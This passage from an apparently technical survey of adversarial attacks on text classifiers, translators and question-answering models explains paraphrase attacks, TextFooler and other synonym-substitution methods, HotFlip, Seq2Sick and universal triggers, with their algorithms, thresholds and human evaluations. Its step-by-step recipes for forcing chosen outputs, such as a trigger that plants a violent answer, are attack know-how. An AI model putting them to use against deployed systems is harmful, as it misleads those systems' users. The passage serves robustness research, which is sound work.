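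SCPN also scored 77.1% on SST, but in a different test. Iyyer's workers labelled the attacked sentence themselves, while Lei's volunteers already knew the original sentiment and only checked whether it had reversed. The gap between 77.1% and 39.8% is more informative, because the same people judged the same texts. One of PLAT's rewrites shows how the gap arises. It changed "Excellent food at this out of the way place" to "I had nothing but fun at this out of the way place", which is still positive but no longer mentions the food.

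### What to check in a reworded sentence

To check a paraphrase attack, a reader has to read both the original and the reworded sentence in full, while for a one-word swap they can just compare the old word with the new one, because the rest of the sentence is unchanged.

Omissions are easy to miss because the remaining text may still be true to the original. SCPN reduced a review that began "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style" to a sentence about the style alone. An automatic check for entailment, whether one text follows from another, can also miss omissions if it runs only from the original to the paraphrase. It would accept "The soup was cold" as a paraphrase of "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us", because the first follows from the second. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) therefore requires entailment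 in both directions.

Paraphrasing can also shift emphasis. SCPN's version of the same review turned "even when its script is not" into "when his script is not", which lost the hint of surprise. PLAT's paraphrase softened a complaint, with "somewhat plummeted" where the original had "really".

Negation needs particular care, because moving a clause can change what a "not" applies to. "I didn't complain because the soup was cold" can mean that the writer complained for some other reason, but the sentence loses that meaning when reordered as "Because the soup was cold, I didn't complain." SCPN moves clauses to the front in this way. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) told a language model to avoid negations when it paraphrased some 53,000 test questions for *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*.

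Undetected errors in paraphrases can distort test results. *FormInv* (2026) describes an audit of MathCheck, a mathematics test with paraphrases written by GPT-4-Turbo. An automated check flagged four faulty paraphrases among 129 groups of problems, and a manual reading of 40 groups found four others the check had missed. Removing the flagged items moved GPT-4o from second to fourth place among the four models compared.

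### How much paraphrase alone changes current models' answers

Attackers no longer need a special paraphrasing network. They can ask a language model for a rewrite that fools a classifier, as *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) does. But most of the recent measurements use ordinary paraphrases that weren't selected for their effect on the model.

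In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions. Rewording the questions usually moved average accuracy by less than five points, but many individual results changed and cancelled each other out. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wording and 37.4% across paraphrases. Yet for 29.7% of the questions, different wordings received different marks (correct, incorrect or not attempted). This matters more to an attacker than the average does, because an attacker needs only one wording that makes the model fail.

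Some of this instability may come from faulty paraphrases. Five annotators judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they disagreed with the automatic filter on 7.6% of pairs. With about eight paraphrases per question, errors at that rate would leave almost half the questions with at least one bad paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with GPT-5 as an extra judge of equivalence. The share of problems on which GPT-4.1's usual result across paraphrases differed from its result on the original wording fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For GPT-3.5 the share stayed at about 13%, so faulty paraphrases don't seem to explain the weaker model's instability.

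Scoring can also exaggerate a model's sensitivity to wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions around a question, not the question itself. With a rigid scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 wordings. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to half a point. Here again, though, results on individual questions changed while the average stayed steady. When people marked a sample of answers from two models, only 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 wordings.

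Newer models do better on plain rewording. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, wrote five paraphrases for each of 436 problems and had models, including GPT-5.5, solve them by writing code. No model's average accuracy changed significantly. Training after the initial learning from text seems to help, though not always. In *Beyond Compression* (2026), with 16 attempts at each version, Qwen3-8B could solve all three paraphrased versions of 33% of mathematics problems before this training and 87% after it. DSMath-7B improved only from 5% to 20%.

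Rewording that rearranges the logic still causes errors. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each, one of which reverses the correct answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. Switching to the passive voice hardly affected it (98.7% consistent), but double negatives lowered its consistency to 84.6%, and changing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining" lowered it to 72.4%.

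More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on all five versions to 85.4%, but left the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", often replying that the answer could not be determined.

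## Replacing words with synonyms: TextFooler and the dispute over lost meaning

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that replaces single words with synonyms, using only the model's predictions and confidence scores. In their own test, readers judged that the altered texts kept most of their labels and meaning. Two other research groups later asked readers a more direct question and concluded that TextFooler's changes usually don't preserve meaning.

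### How TextFooler picks its replacements

In an example with invented scores, a sentiment classifier gives the review "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" a 94% probability of being negative. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far that probability falls. Deleting "ignored" lowers the probability to 62%, so the word's importance is 0.32. Deleting "cold" lowers it to 71%, an importance of 0.23. Deleting "waiter", "soup" or "us" makes almost no difference.

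In general, the importance of a word w in a text X with the correct label Y is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

where F_Y is the model's score for Y. If deleting the word is enough to change the prediction, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves such words up the list. It then drops common function words like "the" and "was", because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

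TextFooler starts with the most important word, "ignored", and looks up as many as 50 words with similar vectors. It discards those with a different part of speech, such as the adjective "oblivious". It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and discards any that change the sentence too much, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a passage into a single vector. The candidates left might look like this:

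| Word replaced | Candidate | Probability of "negative" | Sentence similarity | What TextFooler does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored | overlooked | 81% | 0.95 | Rejects it |
| ignored | disregarded | 70% | 0.93 | Keeps it, as the lowest probability |
| cold | chilly | 55% | 0.96 | Rejects it |
| cold | icy | 46% | 0.94 | Keeps it, as the more similar of two that work |
| cold | frigid | 41% | 0.91 | Rejects it |

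No replacement for "ignored" brings the probability below 50%, so TextFooler keeps the one that lowers it most and moves on to "cold". Two replacements for "cold" change the prediction to "positive", and TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence more similar to the original, even though the other lowers the probability further. The result is "The soup was icy and the waiter disregarded us", which is still plainly a complaint.

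TextFooler's search is greedy, so it never revises a replacement once made. The attack is also untargeted, though Wang and colleagues later used a targeted version as a baseline for T3.

### The word vectors and the similarity limits

Ordinary word vectors would be a poor source of synonyms because words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues found in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) that the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in one widely used set included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". TextFooler uses vectors that they adjusted to correct this.

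The adjustment, counter-fitting, uses a distance d between two words that equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Words with vectors in the same direction have a distance of 0, and words with vectors at right angles have a distance of 1. Counter-fitting moves the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties:

- max(0, 1 − d) for each pair of antonyms, which pushes them apart until they are at right angles;
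- d for each pair of synonyms, which pulls them together;
- max(0, d − d₀) for each pair of words that started close together, where d₀ is their old distance, which keeps the rest of the vocabulary roughly in place.

Mrkšić and colleagues took about 32,000 synonym pairs and 13,000 antonym pairs from existing dictionaries and databases. After the adjustment, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". "Afford" is related to price but isn't a synonym, and TextFooler relies on its part-of-speech filter to exclude it.

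Counter-fitting doesn't separate the senses of a word, because each word still has only one vector. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" by replacing "shows" with "testify", which suits a different sense of "show".

Two similarity limits determine how far TextFooler can stray from the original text. The TextFooler paper gives a minimum cosine of 0.7 between the old and new word, but according to a note in TextAttack's reimplementation, the released code uses 0.5. The sentence limit was meant to be an angular similarity of at least 0.5, which would allow two sentence vectors to be up to 90 degrees apart. The code mistakenly leaves out a division by π, which makes the check stricter, allowing only about 29 degrees, equal to a cosine of 0.878.

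Even so, a text can drift far from the original. The code compares each new version with the one before the latest swap, so small changes can add up to a large one. It also compares only a 15-word window, and TextAttack's version skips the sentence check for texts shorter than that, such as the nine-word soup review.

### The attack results and the first human test

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. BERT's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp restaurant reviews, from 86.0% to 11.5% on single-sentence film reviews and from 94.2% to 12.5% on news articles sorted into four topics. It fell from 89.4% to 4.0% on inference pairs, where the model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. TextFooler changed about 14% of the words in the Yelp reviews and 22% in the news articles. An attack on a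 single-sentence film review took 166 queries on average, far fewer than AddAny can need.

TextFooler's ranking of words matters a great deal. When words were replaced in random order instead, in the same proportion, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the film reviews correctly. The sentence check matters much less. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 6.2%, so the check can't have been blocking many attacks.

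TextFooler easily made a model classify real news articles as fake, but making it classify fake articles as real was much harder. Someone who wanted to spread fake news would need to do the latter. This result is relevant to targeted attacks even though the task has only two labels.

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 attacks on film reviews, built against an LSTM, and 100 on inference pairs, built against BERT. Two native English speakers did each task. Their labels for the original and the attacked text agreed on 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the inference pairs. The judges also rated each attacked text as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the averages were 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the inference pairs. For grammar, the attacked texts scored only about 0.2 points lower than the originals on a five-point scale.

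These figures are less reassuring than they look. As with SCPN, there is no matching figure for unaltered texts, and the judges answered the kind of similarity question that Morris and colleagues object to.

### What happens when the changes must preserve meaning

Morris and colleagues asked crowdworkers their stricter question, whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". Ten workers rated each of 100 successful attacks per dataset, seeing the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. TextFooler's attacks averaged 3.28 on the scale from 1 to 5, close to "not sure" and well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required.

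Some of the attacks explain the low ratings. In a positive review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A person who read only the second version might well call it negative, as BERT did. In another review, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". It doesn't replace "not" or "never" because they are on its list of function words, but "hardly" isn't on that list.

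Readers could also often tell that a review had been altered. Given a mixture of original and attacked film reviews, they correctly labelled 69.2% as real or computer-altered. They recognised 57% of the attacked reviews and wrongly suspected about 19% of the originals.

Morris and colleagues then looked for limits that matched human judgement. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between words. They then ran the attack at five minimum sentence similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 results at each. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning had survived. They measured sentence similarity with a BERT-based encoder, so 0.98 isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878. They also added a grammar checker,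 LanguageTool, and compared each version with the stricter rules in place.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
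| Inference pairs (SNLI) | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Inference pairs (MNLI) | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word limit accounts for most of the fall in success. Removing it while keeping the other rules raised success to between 53% and 87%. Removing the sentence limit raised it only to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar checker had little effect.

TextFooler's looser limits had also distorted comparisons with other attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported that it had a higher success rate than an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, which breeds many altered versions of a text and keeps the best. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed over 40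 times as many queries.

Strict limits may still allow replacements that aren't good synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that different forms of the same word, such as "recommend" and "recommends", tend to have closer vectors than real synonyms do. A higher limit on word similarity therefore favours changes of ending. LanguageTool doesn't reliably catch these changes. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported an average of only 0.97 errors. One of the strict attack's successes changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". Although "films" isn't really a synonym of "film", the example still shows a model error, because no reader would take the second version for a recommendation.

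Chiang and Lee also tested the Universal Sentence Encoder on news texts. Replacing words with their antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The score stayed above roughly 0.80 even when they substituted random common words. Requiring a minimum score does little to protect meaning, because one wrong word in a long sentence barely changes the sentence's vector.

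### Dictionaries and BERT as sources of synonyms

Other attacks share TextFooler's general plan but find replacement words elsewhere. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS shortly before TextFooler. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet and, for each word, finds the one that most lowers the correct label's probability. It then weights each drop by the word's importance to set the order of replacement.

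WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools the synonyms for all senses. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 PWWS swaps in news texts and found that only 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense, while 75.4% used one for a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would fit but "urge" would not. Chiang and Lee used a program to identify each word's sense, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

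PWWS also replaces names and numbers with others of the same type, choosing ones that are common in texts with other labels. In one film review, its only change was to turn the reviewer's score of "1/10" into "7". The model then classified the review as positive, which was reasonable given the new score.

Two attacks from 2020 use BERT to find words that fit the context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. It can also insert new words beside existing ones. BERT may suggest a word that fits the gap but reverses the meaning, such as "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". *BAE* uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to filter out such changes, although Chiang and Lee's results suggest that it is a weak safeguard against antonyms.

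In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) use BERT to suggest replacements for a word while leaving the original visible. They do this because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could not rule out "dog". For sentiment tasks, they also use a dictionary to remove antonyms from the suggestions. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, a far smaller share than TextFooler needed.

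### Rating one swap at a time

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to judge word swaps from all four attacks. The workers saw each swap in a fragment of about 11 words, with the changed word highlighted, rather than in the whole text. Five workers rated each of 100 swaps per attack, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), on whether they agreed that it preserved the fragment's meaning.

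TextFooler had the highest average score, 3.47, but still below the neutral score of 4. Only 24% of its swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and the shares were lower for PWWS (13%), BERT-Attack (7%) and BAE (3%).

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it passes. (They use "valid" for what this report calls meaning preservation.) If a share q of swaps passes and swaps are independent, the share of attacks that pass is approximately

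p(pass) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. With q = 0.24, an attack with one swap passes 24% of the time, one with two swaps 5.8% of the time (0.24²), and one with three swaps 1.4% of the time (0.24³). Adding up attacks of every length, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve meaning, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is the source of their claim that 96 to 99% of attacks fail.

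Nearly all of TextFooler's 4% must come from its shortest attacks. In a large set of its attacks on Yelp reviews, 26% changed only one or two words. If half of those changed one word and half changed two, they would contribute 3.9 percentage points (0.13 × 24% + 0.13 × 5.8%), while the other 74% could add at most one point.

#### Whether the swaps are independent

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps in a text aren't independent. Some texts probably contain many words with good synonyms, and others very few. If 66% of swaps passed in three texts out of ten and 6% passed in the other seven, the overall share would still be 24%, but 8.6% of attacks with three swaps would pass, about six times as many as under independence. Even in the extreme case, where all the swaps in a text pass or fail together, only 24% of these attacks would pass.

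They argue that their estimate is generous if anything, first because TextFooler chooses its last swap for similarity, so the earlier swaps should be worse than average. That lowers the chance that all the swaps in a long attack pass. But a one-swap attack has only a last swap, so more than 24% of those may pass, and these short attacks dominate the total. They also argue that people who see several changes at once will probably judge them more harshly than a single change. This is plausible, but they didn't have people rate whole attacked texts.

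The sample is also small. An observed share of 24% in 100 swaps is compatible with a true share of about 16% to 32%, which puts the figure for three independent swaps between 0.4% and 3.3%.

#### Whether the threshold is too strict

A pass mark of 5 out of 7 requires workers to agree only "somewhat" on average. With a mark of 6, just 12% of TextFooler's swaps pass, and three independent swaps would all pass less than 0.2% of the time. For half of all attacks with three swaps to succeed, 79% of swaps would have to pass. Even a pass mark of 4 probably wouldn't let that many through, since the average swap scored below neutral.

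The 96% figure is therefore imprecise, but only very different ratings would bring it below 50%. By the same arithmetic, targeted attacks would preserve meaning less often, because they generally have to change the model's output more. If it took three swaps to get any wrong rating but six to get five stars, the chance that every swap preserved the meaning would fall from 1.4% to about 0.02%.

Hauser and colleagues think the strict limits Morris and colleagues chose also reject many swaps that people would accept, because some swaps with lower similarity scores passed their test. They therefore tried gentler corrections. Comparing each new version with the original text, at the same 0.878 limit, cut TextFooler's success from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews, so much of the attack's reported success had come from letting the text drift away from the original.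 With a word limit of 0.8 and a sentence limit of 0.9, success fell to 7.5% and 11.1%.

Training BERT on texts with randomly chosen near-synonyms further lowered the success rate of the attack that compares with the original text, to 16.1% on news and 13.7% on Yelp. Taking a vote among the model's predictions for eight randomly altered copies of each input brought success below 4%. But the attacks were built against the model without the vote, so an attacker who could query the complete system might do better.

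### Why a text can lose meaning and keep its label

A text that fails the test of meaning preservation may still be a valid attack if people still label it correctly. Garg and Ramakrishnan included TextFooler in their human test, in which three people labelled the sentiment of each review. On three sets of reviews, people labelled 90 to 96% of the originals correctly and 79 to 83% of TextFooler's versions. People's accuracy therefore fell by between 7 and 17 percentage points, while BERT's accuracy on the same kinds of text fell by more than half. For most of the attacked reviews, the model's answer was wrong when judged against the labels people gave.

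| Attack | People's accuracy on original reviews | People's accuracy on attacked reviews | Single swaps rated above 5 out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90–96% | 79–83% | 24% |
| PWWS | 93–98% | 88–93% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 91% | 85% | 7% |
| BAE (replacing words only) | 90–96% | 84–85% | 3% |

The label figures for PWWS and BERT-Attack come from Ren and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who used other reviews and models, so they don't show which attack best preserves labels. Comparing the figures within each row is more useful. Hauser and colleagues' workers judged that almost none of BAE's swaps preserved the meaning, yet people labelled its attacked reviews nearly as well as the originals. In a review of a restaurant's service, for instance, BAE changed "great" to "decent" and "perfect" to "outstanding". "Decent" is weaker praise than "great", but the review is still positive.

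People can often still judge a review's sentiment after some words are replaced, because a review usually contains several clues to the writer's opinion and there are only two labels. Inference is more sensitive to individual words. People's accuracy on inference pairs fell from 90% to 70% under BERT-Attack. Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence about a running kid, from which "a kid is running" follows but "a girl is running" does not. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would barely affect the sentiment of a review, but here it changes the correct answer.

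The wording of the questions explains part of the remaining disagreement. On single-sentence film reviews, Jin and colleagues' judges gave an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues' workers gave an average of 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues asked about meaning instead of similarity. They also highlighted the changes, which makes them harder to overlook.

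Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two studies also differed in their judges and in the model under attack. Neither study asked the same people both questions about the same texts, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from wording. A carefully worded question can still produce wrong answers. When Hauser and colleagues first asked about isolated word pairs, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers added an explanation that two words may both fit a sentence without meaning the same thing, and used pairs such as "good" and "bad" to filter out careless answers.

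Readers may still notice an attack that keeps the label. On one of Garg and Ramakrishnan's sets of reviews, people rated the originals 4.26 out of 5 for naturalness and TextFooler's versions 3.17. That gap is larger than the 0.2-point difference in grammar ratings in the first human test. A later survey of 378 people examined how readily readers notice such changes.

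## Forcing a chosen output with selected words: Seq2Sick and universal triggers

TextFooler lowers the correct label's score until any wrong label scores highest. A targeted attack must raise the score of one particular output, and far fewer replacement words have that effect. Seq2Sick and universal triggers are targeted word-level attacks that use the model's gradients to find suitable words.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

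Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) showed in *HotFlip* how to estimate the effect of every possible swap from a single gradient calculation. The gradient is taken of the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a specified output a low probability. In classification, the loss for a class is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives that class. A targeted attacker tries to lower the loss for the chosen wrong class.

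For a swap of one word, the estimate is

change in loss ≈ (new − old) · gradient

where "new" and "old" are the two words' vectors and the gradient is taken at the old word's position. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

In the cold-soup review, the model gave five stars a probability of 1.3%, so the loss for five stars is about 4.3. Suppose word vectors have only two numbers, the vector for "cold" is (1.0, 2.0), and the gradient at "cold" is (0.5, −1.0).

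| Replacement | Vector | Difference from "cold" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| chilly | (1.2, 2.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.0 |
| frozen | (1.6, 1.8) | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| crisp | (0.8, 2.6) | (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.7 |

The best choice is "crisp", which should lower the loss to about 3.6 and double the probability of five stars to about 2.6%. Five stars would still be far from the most likely rating, so the attacker would need more swaps. The swap would also change the meaning, because the text would describe the soup as crisp instead of cold.

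The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is accurate only for small steps, and replacing one word with another is rarely a small step. Attackers therefore use the estimate to shortlist the best few candidates, then run the model on each.

HotFlip was untargeted and mainly swapped characters. For example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made a classifier label an article about Soweto as science and technology instead of world news. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou showed how to target such attacks in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018). Their attack removes a word from a translation by raising the loss for that word, and inserts another by lowering the loss for it. An attacker who can choose the inserted word can do more harm than one who only produces nonsense. Translating "good morning" as "attack them", for instance, could get somebody arrested.

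Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words in film reviews. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word and have a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. With one or two swaps, they found 41 successful attacks, 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly. Some of these strengthened praise inside a negative review, for example by changing "good" to "terrific". The review classifier had only two labels to choose between, while Seq2Sick has to make a model choose a particular word from a whole vocabulary.

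### How Seq2Sick makes chosen words appear

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacked models that turn one text into another, such as translators and programs that write headlines from news sentences. The attacker picks one or more keywords, and the attack succeeds only if all of them appear in the output. In the paper's example, replacing "hilft" ("helps") with "verhaftet" ("arrests") in a German translation would change a policeman helping protesters into one arresting them.

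The model writes its output one position at a time and gives every word in its vocabulary a logit at each position. For one keyword k, the loss is

L = min over t of max(−ε, best other logit at t − logit of k at t)

where t runs over the positions in the output. Suppose that "verhaftet" trails the leading word by 6.0 at the first position, 1.5 at the second and 4.0 at the third. The loss is then 1.5, and the attack concentrates on the second position because it is the easiest to win. The margin ε stops the attack from pushing any further once the keyword is comfortably ahead. With several keywords, the attack adds up their losses and closes off any position that one keyword has already won, so that two keywords don't compete for the same place.

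To lower this loss, Seq2Sick adds a shift δᵢ to the vector of each input word i. An attack that shifted every word a little would end up replacing most of the sentence, so Cheng and colleagues add a penalty called group lasso:

λ × (‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖)

Here ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of the shift for word i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In each round, the penalty shortens every shift by the same fixed amount and sets any shift shorter than that to zero. If the amount is 0.5, a shift of length 3.0 shrinks to 2.5, while a shift of length 0.3 becomes zero and its word stays the same. The more common penalty on squared lengths shrinks all shifts by the same proportion, so small ones never reach zero and almost every word changes.

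A shifted vector usually doesn't match any word, so Seq2Sick moves it to the nearest real word in every round. When Cheng and colleagues instead did this only at the end, all 100 of their test attacks failed. A further penalty discourages shifts that lead far from any word.

| Keywords | Success on headlines | Words changed, of about 30 | Success on translations | Words changed, of about 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
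| One | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The attacked models were LSTMs. Against a Transformer, the newer design that BERT also uses, the attack's success rate with one keyword was 17% lower. The number of changed words is a bigger limitation, since forcing two keywords into a translation requires replacing about a third of the input sentence.

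### Whether the model was wrong to write the keyword

Several of the successful attacks put the keyword's meaning into the input. Seq2Sick replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes" to get "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into a translation about two men on a beach. "Hund" was a correct translation, because the altered input contained "dog". Seq2Sick also inserted "detectives" and "apprehended" to get "police arrest" into a headline about food shortages in North Korea.

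Cheng and colleagues checked meaning with an online sentiment classifier, which gave a different label to only 2.2% of 500 attacked sentences. But the classifier would miss a change of topic, such as from food shortages to detectives, if the sentiment stayed the same. The attacked sentences were also much less like ordinary English. On one set of news sentences, perplexity rose from 102 to 160 when the attack forced one keyword into the output, and to 352 when it forced two.

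Michel and colleagues suggested in 2019 that researchers check whether an attack had added a translation of the keyword to the source text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with an English–Chinese dictionary in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*. Against a Transformer translator, Seq2Sick succeeded on 59.2% of sentences, but in 44.2% of those successes the altered English contained a translation of the Chinese keyword that wasn't in the original. Excluding these cases lowers the success rate to about 33%. The true rate may be lower still, because a dictionary doesn't list every related word that could justify the keyword's appearance in the translation.

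Wu and colleagues instead propose making the correct translation of a word disappear from the output without changing that word in the source. The attacker then can't succeed by inserting the desired output into the source, but no longer controls what replaces the correct translation.

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) kept the original goal and improved the search. They measured similarity between words with vectors from a separate language model instead of the translator's own. They forced the word for "war" into 99.3% of French and 83.8% of German translations, compared with 86.7% and 27.4% for Seq2Sick. They judged the altered sentences with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Chiang and Lee found detects changes in meaning poorly.

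### One trigger for every input

Seq2Sick needs a new search for every sentence. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of words, a trigger, that pushes the model towards the same output whatever text it is attached to. They minimise the average loss for the target output over a whole set of inputs:

minimise over trigger: average over x of L(target, f(trigger + x))

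Here f is the model and x is an input. The search for a three-word trigger has four steps:

1. Put "the the the" in front of a batch of texts, for example positive film reviews.
2. Calculate the loss for the target label and average its gradient over the batch.
3. For each position in the trigger, use the dot-product estimate to list the 20 most promising words.
4. Run the model on these candidates, keep the best, and repeat with another batch.

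For harder tasks, the search keeps several partial triggers instead of only the best one. An attacker needs white-box access to build a trigger but not to use it, so they could publish one for others to copy.

For sentiment classification, Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion from their triggers, because putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would be a trivial way to change the prediction. Their search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

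Inference has three labels, so an attacker can choose between two wrong ones. When the second sentence followed from the first, putting "nobody" in front of it made one model label 99.4% of the pairs as contradictions. Putting "championship" there instead made the model label 98.4% of them neutral. Contradictory pairs were harder to attack. The most effective word, "impress", lowered the model's accuracy on them only from 84.8% to 63.8%.

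Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data, where "nobody" is more strongly associated with contradiction than any other word. Adding "no" or "tv", two other words common in contradictions, reduced accuracy on true inferences to about 2% without any gradient search.

For question answering, they chose a false answer for each type of question and searched for words to put around it. An attack counted as successful only if the model returned exactly that answer. One SQuAD passage explains that Nikola Tesla walked 8 to 10 miles a day for exercise. After they added "why how because to kill american people" to the passage, the model gave "to kill american people" as his reason for walking.

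| Question | Planted answer | Success with the answer alone | Success with the full trigger | Same trigger on another model, QANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | to kill american people | 0.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| Who | donald trump | 13.8% | 48.3% | 21.9% |
| When | january 2014 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 20.8% |
| Where | new york | 16.9% | 46.7% | 9.4% |

The first two success columns are for BiDAF, the model used to build the triggers. A shortened "why" trigger worked on 72.9% of "why" questions on a third model, which is the source of the 72% in the paper's abstract.

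The surrounding words matter more than the planted answer. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the finished trigger raised its success on BiDAF to 49.2%. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the "who", "when" and "where" triggers worked every time. BiDAF was apparently looking for something that resembled the answer to a "where" question and paying little attention to the rest. This is close to the shortcut that Jia and Liang exploited with AddSent, but here the attacker controls the answer. (Wang and colleagues later used both Seq2Sick and universal triggers as baselines for T3, and attacks on reasoning models have revived the idea of a reusable trigger.)

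### When the trigger is a negation

A trigger leaves every word of the original in place but can still change the text's meaning. "Nobody a man is making music" is ungrammatical, but a reader may well take it as a denial, in which case the model's switch to "contradiction" would be reasonable.

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, examined this problem in fact checking. They used a model based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They then searched for one-word triggers that change the label when placed in front of the claim. For each of the six possible changes from one label to another, they listed the three strongest triggers. Eight of these 18 were negation words such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither".

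Negations worked best on supported claims. Adding "nothing" to the front of these claims, with "refuted" as the target, cut the model's F1 score on them from 0.938 to 0.017. F1 combines the share of claims with a given label that the model finds and how often it is right when it uses that label. But if "nothing" denies the claim, "refuted" is the correct answer.

Atanasova and colleagues then added a second objective to the search. A separate model scored how similar the claim was with and without the trigger, and the search looked for words that lowered the fact checker's loss for the target label while keeping that similarity high. The triggers became much weaker:

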